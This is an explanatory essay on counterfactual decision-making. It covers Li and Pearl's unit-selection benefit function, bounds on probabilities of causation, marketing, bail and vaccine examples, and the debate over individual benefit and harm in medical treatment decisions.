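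Koch and Imai (2025) proved in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that gain equality is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, and without an assumption such as monotonicity, even unlimited trial data does not in general determine f. If the company states separate payoffs for making the offer and for withholding it, only the differences between them need to satisfy the equality.

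### The phone-contract example

Li and Pearl's main example is a mobile carrier that might offer a renewal discount to either of two groups. A complier is worth $100, a profit of $140 minus the $40 discount. A defier costs $140 and a never-taker costs nothing. An always-taker costs $60, because the company gives away the $40 discount and expects to give $20 more in later discounts. That extra $20 makes σ equal to 20 instead of 0.

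All the data are invented, so the true shares of the response types are available for comparison.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed with the offer | 262 of 350 | 87 of 350 |
| Renewed without the offer | 175 of 350 | 52 of 350 |
| Renewal rate in observational data | 70% | 30% |
| True share of compliers | 30% | 20% |
| True share of always-takers | 45% | 5% |
| True share of never-takers | 20% | 65% |
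| True share of defiers | 5% | 10% |
| A/B score 100·P(y_x) − 100·P(y_{x'}) | $25 | $10 |
| A/B score 100·P(y_x) − 140·P(y_{x'}) | $4.86 | $4.06 |
| Li and Pearl's interval for f | −$5.14 to −$0.11 | $2.11 to $4.06 |
| Li and Pearl's midpoint | −$2.63 | $3.09 |
| Trial score 100·P(y_x) − 160·P(y_{x'}) | −$5.14 | $1.09 |
| True value of f | −$4 | $3 |

Both of the A/B scores that Li and Pearl consider rank group 1 higher, although the offer would lose money there. Li and Pearl's own midpoints correctly rank group 2 higher, and they present this as evidence that their criterion is better than A/B testing.

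The A/B scores fail because they use the wrong payoffs. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Unit Selection*, show that a score of the form a·P(y_x) − b·P(y_{x'}) is a benefit function with payoffs of a for compliers, a − b for always-takers, 0 for never-takers and −b for defiers. With weights of 100 and 100, each always-taker counts as a loss of $0, and with weights of 100 and 140, as a loss of $40, when the correct figure is $60. Almost half of group 1 are always-takers, so even the $20 difference is enough to make a loss look like a profit.

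The trial score, which follows from Li and Pearl's formula, uses a weight of 160 and charges the full $60. It also selects group 2 and rejects group 1, using only the A/B test. Its only error is counting each defier as a $160 loss instead of a $140 loss. The trial score is slightly closer to the true value than the midpoint is in group 1, but the midpoint is much closer in group 2.

The trial also shows that this error cannot affect the decision. Without the observational data, the interval for group 1 is unchanged, and the interval for group 2 is $1.09 to $4.06. The offer therefore loses money in group 1 and makes money in group 2, however many defiers there are. In this example, the improvement over the A/B scores comes from using the right payoffs, not from the counterfactual bounds.

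Sampling error is a bigger problem. With 350 customers in each arm of the trial, chance would typically move the trial score by about $4.90 in group 1 and $3.80 in group 2. A real company with these results could not be confident that either group's score had the right sign.

The company could also avoid the counterfactual term by running a longer trial. The extra $20 represents discounts that always-takers may demand later, which would eventually show up in the accounts. If the company measured the total profit from each customer instead of a single renewal, the difference in average profit between the two arms would estimate f.

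### When the bounds would change a decision

The bounds matter when σ is far enough from 0, and the possible share of defiers is large enough, that f could be positive or negative. This is most likely when the decision-maker cares why an outcome happened as well as whether it did.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives an example from criminal justice. A judge can release people before trial or impose cash bail, and 6/7 of people avoid rearrest with bail and 5/6 with release. Bail may prevent some rearrests and cause others, and the judge thinks causing one is twice as bad as failing to prevent one. In Li and Pearl's terms, the payoffs of bail are 0.5 for compliers, −1 for defiers and 0 for everyone else, so σ is −0.5. The trial rates allow PNS to be anything from 1/42 to 1/6, which puts f between −0.060 and 0.012. Bail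 is the better choice only if fewer than 1 in 21 people are compliers, and the trial can't settle whether that is true. A longer trial would not help, because the judge gives extra weight to harm the court causes, and the trial rates don't show how many rearrests bail causes.

Dawid and Senn reject payoffs that depend on outcomes nobody will see. Koch and colleagues reply that such payoffs satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the decision-maker's preferences cover what would have happened under each option as well as what did happen.

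Li and Pearl's 2022 paper gives an example where observational data do change the conclusion. A vaccine has a payoff of 1 for each person it protects and −1 for everyone else, including those it doesn't affect. The benefit function f is then 2·PNS − 1, which is positive only if the vaccine protects more than half the group. In the trial, 70% of group 2 escape infection with the vaccine and 30% without it, which on its own puts f between −0.2 and 0.4. The paper narrows this range to between 0.3 and 0.4. That result follows if only 5% of the group escaped infection in the observational data, although the paper labels that figure as the rate among the vaccinated. Always-takers, who escape infection with or without the vaccine, would all be among that 5%. At least 65% of the group must then be compliers, the people the vaccine protects, so f is at least 0.3.

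The example is as contrived as Mr. A's lawsuit, because given the true shares in the paper, a 5% rate means that every complier refused the vaccine and every defier took it. The paper's conclusion against vaccinating group 1 is weaker still. The bounds on f for that group are −0.4 and 0.2, which don't determine its sign, so the conclusion rests on the midpoint alone. Vaccination would cut infections in group 1 from 70% to 40%. The true value of f is negative only because a useless dose has the same payoff as an infection that the vaccine causes.

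### Narrower bounds and more options

Researchers have since tried to narrow the intervals. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Unit Selection with Causal Diagram*, show that knowing which variables influence which can narrow the bounds "enough to change decisions". For example, suppose that half of all customers renew with an offer and half renew without it, so that PNS could be anything from 0 to 0.5. If 90% of one half of the customer base renew with the offer and 10% without, and the figures are reversed in the other half, PNS is 0.8 to 0.9 in the first half and 0 to 0.1 in the second, which gives 0.4 to 0.5 overall. A company that could tell the two halves apart would make the offer only to the first half.

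Observational data also cost money. *Epsilon-Identifiability of Causal Quantities* (2023) gives a way to check, before collecting any, whether the sign of f is already determined, as it is in the phone-contract example.

*Unit Selection with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends the benefit function to several treatments and outcomes by assigning a payoff to each pattern of responses. Koch and Imai found that a trial is enough to compare the options in this wider setting exactly when the payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome under one option, plus any term that is the same whatever the decision. With three or more options, a payoff of this kind can lead to choices that no payoff based on actual outcomes alone would produce, which cannot happen with only two. For instance, a judge choosing between release, supervision and detention might assign a lower payoff to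 detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision. This payoff is counterfactual but involves only one unseen outcome at a time, so the judge can compare the options using trial data without any bounds.

### Small groups

Selection works best with detailed characteristics, but using more of them leaves fewer people in each group. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million groups. *Unit Selection* (2022), a paper on learning the benefit function from finite data, began a line of work that uses machine learning to estimate the scores of groups with too few people. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) tests five kinds of model for this task.

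In *Learning Probabilities of Causation with Mask-Augmented Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on the few groups with reliable data and used them to predict the PNS bounds for all the others. In four simulated populations, with samples of 100,000 to 200,000 people, the average error was about 0.03, roughly 80% lower than with simpler methods. In the phone-contract example, an error of 0.03 in PNS would change f by only $0.60.

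In *Identifying counterfactual probabilities using bivariate distributions and uplift modeling*, Verhelst and Bontempi (2026) question the use of midpoints. They first predict each customer's probability of leaving with and without an offer, then assume a particular family of distributions for the response types and fit it to those predictions. In two simulations, their estimates of each response type's share of the population had at least a hundred times less squared error than the midpoints. For individual customers, the improvement was similar in one simulation but slight in the other. The accuracy of the estimates depends on the assumed distribution.

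### Searching for the best group when the model is known

Li and Pearl's 2019 paper shows how to score a group but not how to search for the best one. Huang and Darwiche (2023), in *An Algorithm and Complexity Results for Causal Unit Selection*, gave the first exact method for that search. They assume a complete structural causal model, so the benefit function f has an exact value rather than bounds. Like Tian and Pearl, they use copies of the model that share background factors. Linking the copies turns f into a single ordinary probability in a larger model, and their algorithm searches for the characteristics that maximize it.

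They also proved that the problem is NP^PP-complete. In practice, there may be exponentially many combinations of characteristics to search, and scoring even one can require adding up a huge number of possible background settings. If the characteristics include all the background factors, they determine every outcome, so scoring is easy and the problem is only NP-complete. Huang and Darwiche (2024), in *Causal Unit Selection using Tractable Arithmetic Circuits*, sped up the search by first converting the model into a network of additions and multiplications. On randomly generated models, this was faster by orders of magnitude. However, few companies have a complete causal model of their customers. In the paper's advertising example, the payoffs are 40, −10, −10 and −60, so σ is 0 and a trial alone would be enough to score any group.

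### Evidence from real use

The Python package Causal ML includes an experimental version of the method. Causal ML's *Unit Selection Based on Counterfactual Logic by Li and Pearl (2019)* states that this version "has not been extensively tested or optimised". The payoffs in the package's demonstration also satisfy gain equality.

The intervals can be wide in practice. Verhelst, Mercier and colleagues (2022), in *Partial counterfactual identification and uplift modeling*, analyzed 11,268 telecom customers at high risk of leaving, whom the company had randomly assigned to receive a retention call or not. In the group it tried to call, 4.03% left, compared with 4.85% of the others. The estimated share of customers who would stay only if called was 4.29%, but the bounds ran from 0.52% to 4.49%, or 58 to 505 people. The difference between the two groups implies a share of at least 0.82%, which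 is above the lower bound, so the predictive model behind the bounds did not quite match the trial. With a σ of $20, an interval this wide would leave f uncertain by about $0.80 per customer, which could matter in a campaign where so few people change their minds.

The best evidence from a live product comes from Google. *Training Machine Learning Models With Causal Logic* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model used to decide whether Gmail's search bar should also show a user's Google Drive files. Showing them helps some users but uses computing resources. In a week-long live test, a model trained with a causal criterion raised the click-through rate on the Drive results by 9.15% compared with the model then in use. Resource use rose by 1.4%, which was not statistically significant.

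The team's criterion was P(y_x | y'), the chance that a user who did not click on a Drive file would have clicked if the results had appeared. They found the full benefit function impractical because they could not determine users' response types. They then replaced P(y_x | y') with a rough lower bound, and estimated P(y_x) from users to whom existing rules had shown the results, not from a random sample. In the live test, the new model worked better than the old one. To test Li and Pearl's claim, Google would have had to compare the new model with one trained on a trial score with the same payoffs.

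## Using individual benefit and harm in medical decisions

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug has a problem like the phone company's, with survival in place of renewal. Compliers are the patients whom the drug saves, and defiers are those whom it kills. Mueller and Pearl call the share of compliers, PNS, the probability of benefit, and the share of defiers the probability of harm. The average treatment effect equals benefit minus harm, so a trial shows the difference but usually not how large either is. Mueller and Pearl argue that patients and doctors need both figures, and that observational data can narrow their possible ranges enough to change a decision. Their critics reply that average effects for the right groups already lead to the best decisions.

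### Who should get a scarce vaccine

Mueller, Li and Pearl (2022), in *Causes of Effects*, imagine a deadly virus and a vaccine in short supply. In a trial, 57% of people over sixty survive with the vaccine and 37% without it, compared with 55% and 45% of younger people. The average effect is 20 points for the old and 10 for the young, so ranking by average effect would put the old first. But the trial results are consistent with the vaccine saving anywhere from 20% to 57% of the old and from 10% to 55% of the young. Observational data could narrow these ranges to 20–40% for the old and 40–55% for the young, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that the young should then come first.

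That policy would lead to more deaths, because a hundred doses add 20 survivors among the old and only 10 among the young. If the vaccine saves at least 40% of young people but raises their survival by only 10 percentage points, it must also kill at least 30% of them.

The observational data suggest a different policy. The lower bound among the young reaches 40% only if either 85% or 15% of them survive when they choose for themselves. If the figure is 85%, young people are very good at judging whether the vaccine suits them, and letting them decide would be better than vaccinating all or none of them.

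### How covariates and causal diagrams narrow the bounds

Most of *Causes of Effects* is about another source of information, the causal diagram, which uses arrows to show which variables influence which. As with the two halves of the customer base, averaging the PNS bounds of separate groups can narrow the bounds for the whole population. The groups can be defined by any characteristic that the treatment cannot affect, such as ancestry, and the averaged bounds are never wider than the original ones.

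For example, suppose that a population is split evenly between two ancestries. A vaccine raises survival from 20% to 75% in the first group and lowers it from 60% to 25% in the second. Taking ancestry into account narrows the range for PNS in the whole population from 10–50% to 27.5–50%. Patients who know their ancestry should use the range for their own group, which is 55–75% for the first and 0–25% for the second. Both lie outside the narrower population range, because that range describes an average of the two groups.

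A diagram can also make a trial unnecessary. In another invented example, 68% of the 464 patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 54% of the 236 who did not, and the manufacturer claims the credit. The comparison is misleading because men recovered more often than women and were also more likely to take the drug. Within each sex, patients who did not take the drug recovered more often than those who did (98% against 88% for men, and 11% against 1% for women). If sex is the only thing that influences both the choice and the recovery, these figures are as good as a trial's. Hardly any women recovered with the drug and hardly any men failed to recover without it, so few people of either sex can be compliers. PNS is at most about 1.5%, which Mueller and colleagues round down to 1%, and at most 7 of the 314 recoveries among users were due to the drug. If the figures for each sex are used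 only to estimate the result of a trial of the whole population, Tian and Pearl's formula gives an upper bound on PNS of 29.7%.

A mediator, a variable through which the treatment works, can also lower the upper bound. Suppose a drug can affect recovery only by causing or preventing inflammation. With or without the drug, 10% of patients have inflammation, and the recovery rate is 50% both for patients with inflammation and for those without it. From the recovery rates alone, PNS could be as high as 50%. But the drug can help only patients whose inflammation it changes. At most 10% of patients have inflammation only with the drug, and at most 10% have it only without the drug, so these patients make up at most 20%. At most half of them can benefit, so PNS is at most 10%.

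In 100,000 randomly generated examples, using a covariate that the treatment could not affect cut the average width of the PNS interval from 0.27 to 0.22. Using a mediator that carried the whole effect cut it from 0.26 to 0.17. A mediator that carried only part of the effect narrowed the interval in just 13% of cases.

Researchers rarely know the whole causal diagram, so Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, add whatever is known as constraints to a program like Tian and Pearl's. For example, data on age from one study and on income from another can both narrow the bounds, even if no study recorded the two together. The method also handles treatments and outcomes with more than two values.

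Shu, Lei and Li (2026), in *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, give formulas for such cases. In their example, a company wants to know how many people would stay healthy if they took a drug against diabetes regularly, develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally, and develop diabetes if they never took it. Each of these three results has a probability above 50%, and the earlier bounds put the share of people for whom all three hold between 0 and 55.1%. Data on family history lower the upper bound to 3.3%, because in each family-history group one of the three results occurs in only 1 person in 30.

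The paper treats this low figure as a reason to doubt the drug. But after adjustment for family history, the same data imply that 63% of people would stay healthy with regular use and only 15% with none. The drug works well on average, although few people respond exactly as the company described.

### A drug with the same trial results for men and women

Mueller and Pearl use a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease to argue that medical decisions should consider individual benefit and harm. In their example, a trial gives almost identical results for men and women. A survey then records what happened to people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug.

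| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Survived in the trial with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Survived in the trial without it | 21% | 21% |
| Chose the drug in the survey | 70% | 70% |
| Survived among those who chose it | 70% | 27% |
| Survived among those who avoided it | 70% | 70% |
| Benefit, from the trial alone | 28–49% | 28–49% |
| Harm, from the trial alone | 0–21% | 0–21% |
| Benefit, from both sources | 49% | 28% |
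| Harm, from both sources | 21% | 0% |

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has to weigh a 49% chance that it will save him against a 21% chance that it will kill him.

The exact figures come from splitting each sex by the treatment people would choose. Among men, 70% choose the drug and 70% of those survive, which is 49% of all men. The trial shows that 49% of all men would survive if everyone took the drug. The men who choose it account for all of these survivors, so every man who avoids it would die if he took it. The men who avoid the drug and survive are 21% of all men, which is also the survival rate when nobody takes it, so every man who chooses the drug would die without it.

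Among women, 19% choose the drug and survive. The trial's 49% survival rate with the drug must therefore include another 30% from women who avoid it. Those women are 30% of the total, so all of them would survive with the drug. They also account for all the survivors without it, so the women who choose the drug would all die without it.

| | Share of their sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
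|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

More men survive if they choose for themselves (70%) than if all of them are treated (49%). For women, treating everyone is better, with 49% surviving compared with 40% if they choose.

Mueller and Pearl suggest looking for a marker, such as a gene, that would identify the men whom the drug would kill. They calculate that withholding the drug from those men would raise male survival to 70%. A man's own choice about taking the drug, which the survey already records, works just as well as a marker. Once a doctor knows that choice, the 21% risk of harm no longer applies to any man. A man who would choose the drug has a 70% chance of being saved by it and no risk of being killed by it, while a man who would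 avoid it has a 70% risk of being killed by it and no chance of being saved.

### What average effects can already do

Dawid and Senn wrote their article in response to this proposal, which they call "dangerously misguided". They mainly argue that the average treatment effect among patients with the same known characteristics already shows which treatment produces more recoveries. If a doctor knows only that the patients are men, 49 out of 100 will survive with the drug and 21 without it. Withholding the drug to avoid harm would spare the 21 men it would kill but lose the 49 it would save. If the doctor knows more about each patient, the right average effect to use is the one among patients who also share those further characteristics.

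In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) distinguish two meanings of harm. A treatment causes counterfactual harm if a patient does worse with it than they would have done without it. It causes interventionist harm if patients with the same relevant characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. What a patient would choose can be one of those characteristics. An experiment can directly measure only interventionist harm.

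In a commentary on that article, Mueller and Pearl objected that counterfactual analysis is "vital" for effective policies. They pointed to their example, in which the drug raises men's survival on average but kills some of them. They also compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which engineers find indispensable for calculating real quantities.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that the comparison was unfair because Mueller and Pearl used the survey only in the counterfactual analysis. With the survey, average effects also reveal the harm. The drug raises survival by 70 points among men who would choose it and lowers it by 70 points among men who would avoid it. They prove that, in general, the two analyses detect harm in exactly the same cases when given the same data.

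The bounds show why. With survival as the outcome y, the lower bound on harm is the largest of 0, P(y) − P(y_x), P(y_{x'}) − P(y), and the sum of those two differences. The first difference can be rewritten as

P(y) − P(y_x) = P(x')·[P(y | x') − P(y_x | x')]

The right-hand side is the share of people who avoid the drug, multiplied by how much the drug would lower their average survival. For men it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second difference is the same product for people who choose the drug. So the lower bound is above zero exactly when the drug lowers average survival in at least one of the two groups. If the drug raises average survival in both, it may still kill some people in each, but neither analysis can detect this.

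Sarvet and Stensrud's result shows that Mueller and Pearl's main example of a decision that needs counterfactuals does not need them. It also supports Mueller and Pearl's claim that data on people's free choices can improve on a trial.

### When the figures can be trusted

Exact values for benefit and harm are rare. Dawid and Senn showed that combining the two kinds of data gives exact values only if, in each of the two groups, at least one option (taking the drug or going without it) makes survival or death certain. The second table above meets this condition because every row contains a 0% or a 100%. Mueller and Pearl describe the example as "an extreme case concocted" to show how the bounds narrow.

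The intervals can still be useful without such certainty. If 52% of men given the drug in the trial had survived, instead of 49%, the share of men who benefit would lie between 49% and 52%, and the share harmed between 18% and 21%.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the trial and the survey describe the same population, and that the drug works equally well whether people choose it or are randomly assigned it. Dawid and Senn doubt that real data often meet such conditions. In their example, Mueller and Pearl infer that the drug harms men because 70% survive in the survey and only 49% in the treated arm of the trial. The same gap could appear if the trial had recruited sicker men, even if the drug harmed nobody. A doctor who trusted the calculation would then withhold a safe drug from the men who avoid it, some of whom it might save.

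Using patients' choices as a guide also requires future patients to choose as those in the survey did. Their choices may change once doctors tell them that their preference predicts whether the drug will kill them. A hospital could test the policy by asking trial participants which treatment they would prefer before assigning treatment at random. The trial would then measure the average effect in each preference group without a separate survey.

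### Whether killing a patient is worse than failing to save one

If a decision-maker cares only about who lives or dies, the payoffs satisfy gain equality and average effects are enough to make the decision. As in the bail example, counterfactual information can change the decision if causing harm counts for more than failing to prevent it.

Suppose a doctor must treat all men alike and gives each death caused by the drug w times the weight of each death it prevents. Treating them is worthwhile if 0.49 is greater than 0.21w, so w must be below about 2.3. A doctor with a weight of 3 would treat women but not men, and could not have discovered this difference from the trial. Male survival would then be 21% instead of 49%. Sarvet and Stensrud write that if policy-makers maximize payoffs of this kind, "in general, more people will die".

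The conflict disappears in this example if the doctor knows what each man would choose. The drug kills none of the men who would choose it and saves none of those who would avoid it, so the best decision is the same for any weight.

Giving harm more weight than benefit has some appeal. Suppose that a high dose of a drug saves 50 patients in every 100 and kills 20, while a low dose saves 30 and kills 1. The high dose leaves one more patient alive, but many doctors would hesitate to kill 19 more people for that. Some researchers believe that such preferences express the medical principle "first, do no harm".

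Sarvet and Stensrud question this reading of the principle. Doctors are normally allowed to use a new treatment if trials show that it is no worse on average than the old one, even though it may kill some patients whom the old one would have saved. They also point out that patients almost never learn their own response type, so nobody can check from a hospital's records whether a policy based on response types has succeeded.

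In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) argue that unequal weights can also produce absurd advice. Suppose someone must fire one of two revolvers at their own head. Each holds one bullet, but one has six chambers and the other has seven, so the seven-chamber gun is safer. If chance has already determined, independently for each gun, whether it would fire its bullet, then switching from six chambers to seven saves the person with probability 6/42 and kills them with probability 5/42. Anyone who counts killing as more than 1.2 times as bad as failing to save would have to recommend the six-chamber gun.

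Gelman and Mikhaeil solve this by treating each person's outcome under each option as a matter of chance. The seven-chamber gun then lowers everyone's risk from 1/6 to 1/7 and harms nobody. Koch and colleagues instead defend the unequal weights, and their axioms hold whether outcomes are fixed or random. In a passage quoted in *The Application Matters* (2026), a post by Gelman's co-author, they accept that the advice looks senseless for revolvers but argue that a physician could reasonably prefer standard care for the same reason. They defend the physician's right to this preference but do not show that patients would benefit from it.

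Counting harmed patients can also fail to produce a consistent ranking. Gelman discusses this result, by Sawant and Stensrud, in a blog post on the page *Survey Statistics*. Suppose treatments A, B and C add 3, 2 and 1 years of life for a third of patients, 1, 3 and 2 years for another third, and 2, 1 and 3 years for the rest. Switching from A to B harms two thirds of patients, as does switching from B to C or from C to A. All three treatments add two years on average, so they are equally good by that measure. Gelman accepts that payoffs based on unseen outcomes can describe how people feel, but rejects them as a standard for institutions.

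Patients have less reason than doctors to use unequal weights. Mueller and Pearl return to their trial in which 10% of patients die with or without a drug, and suppose that the drug also relieves pain. They expect everyone to accept the drug if it affects nobody's survival, but many to refuse it if it kills 10% and saves another 10%. In both cases, a patient who knows nothing else has a 10% chance of dying whether or not they take the drug, so taking it is the better choice if they care only about surviving and avoiding pain. The difference between the two cases matters more to a doctor who would feel responsible for deaths the drug caused, or to a researcher deciding whether to look for a way to predict those deaths.
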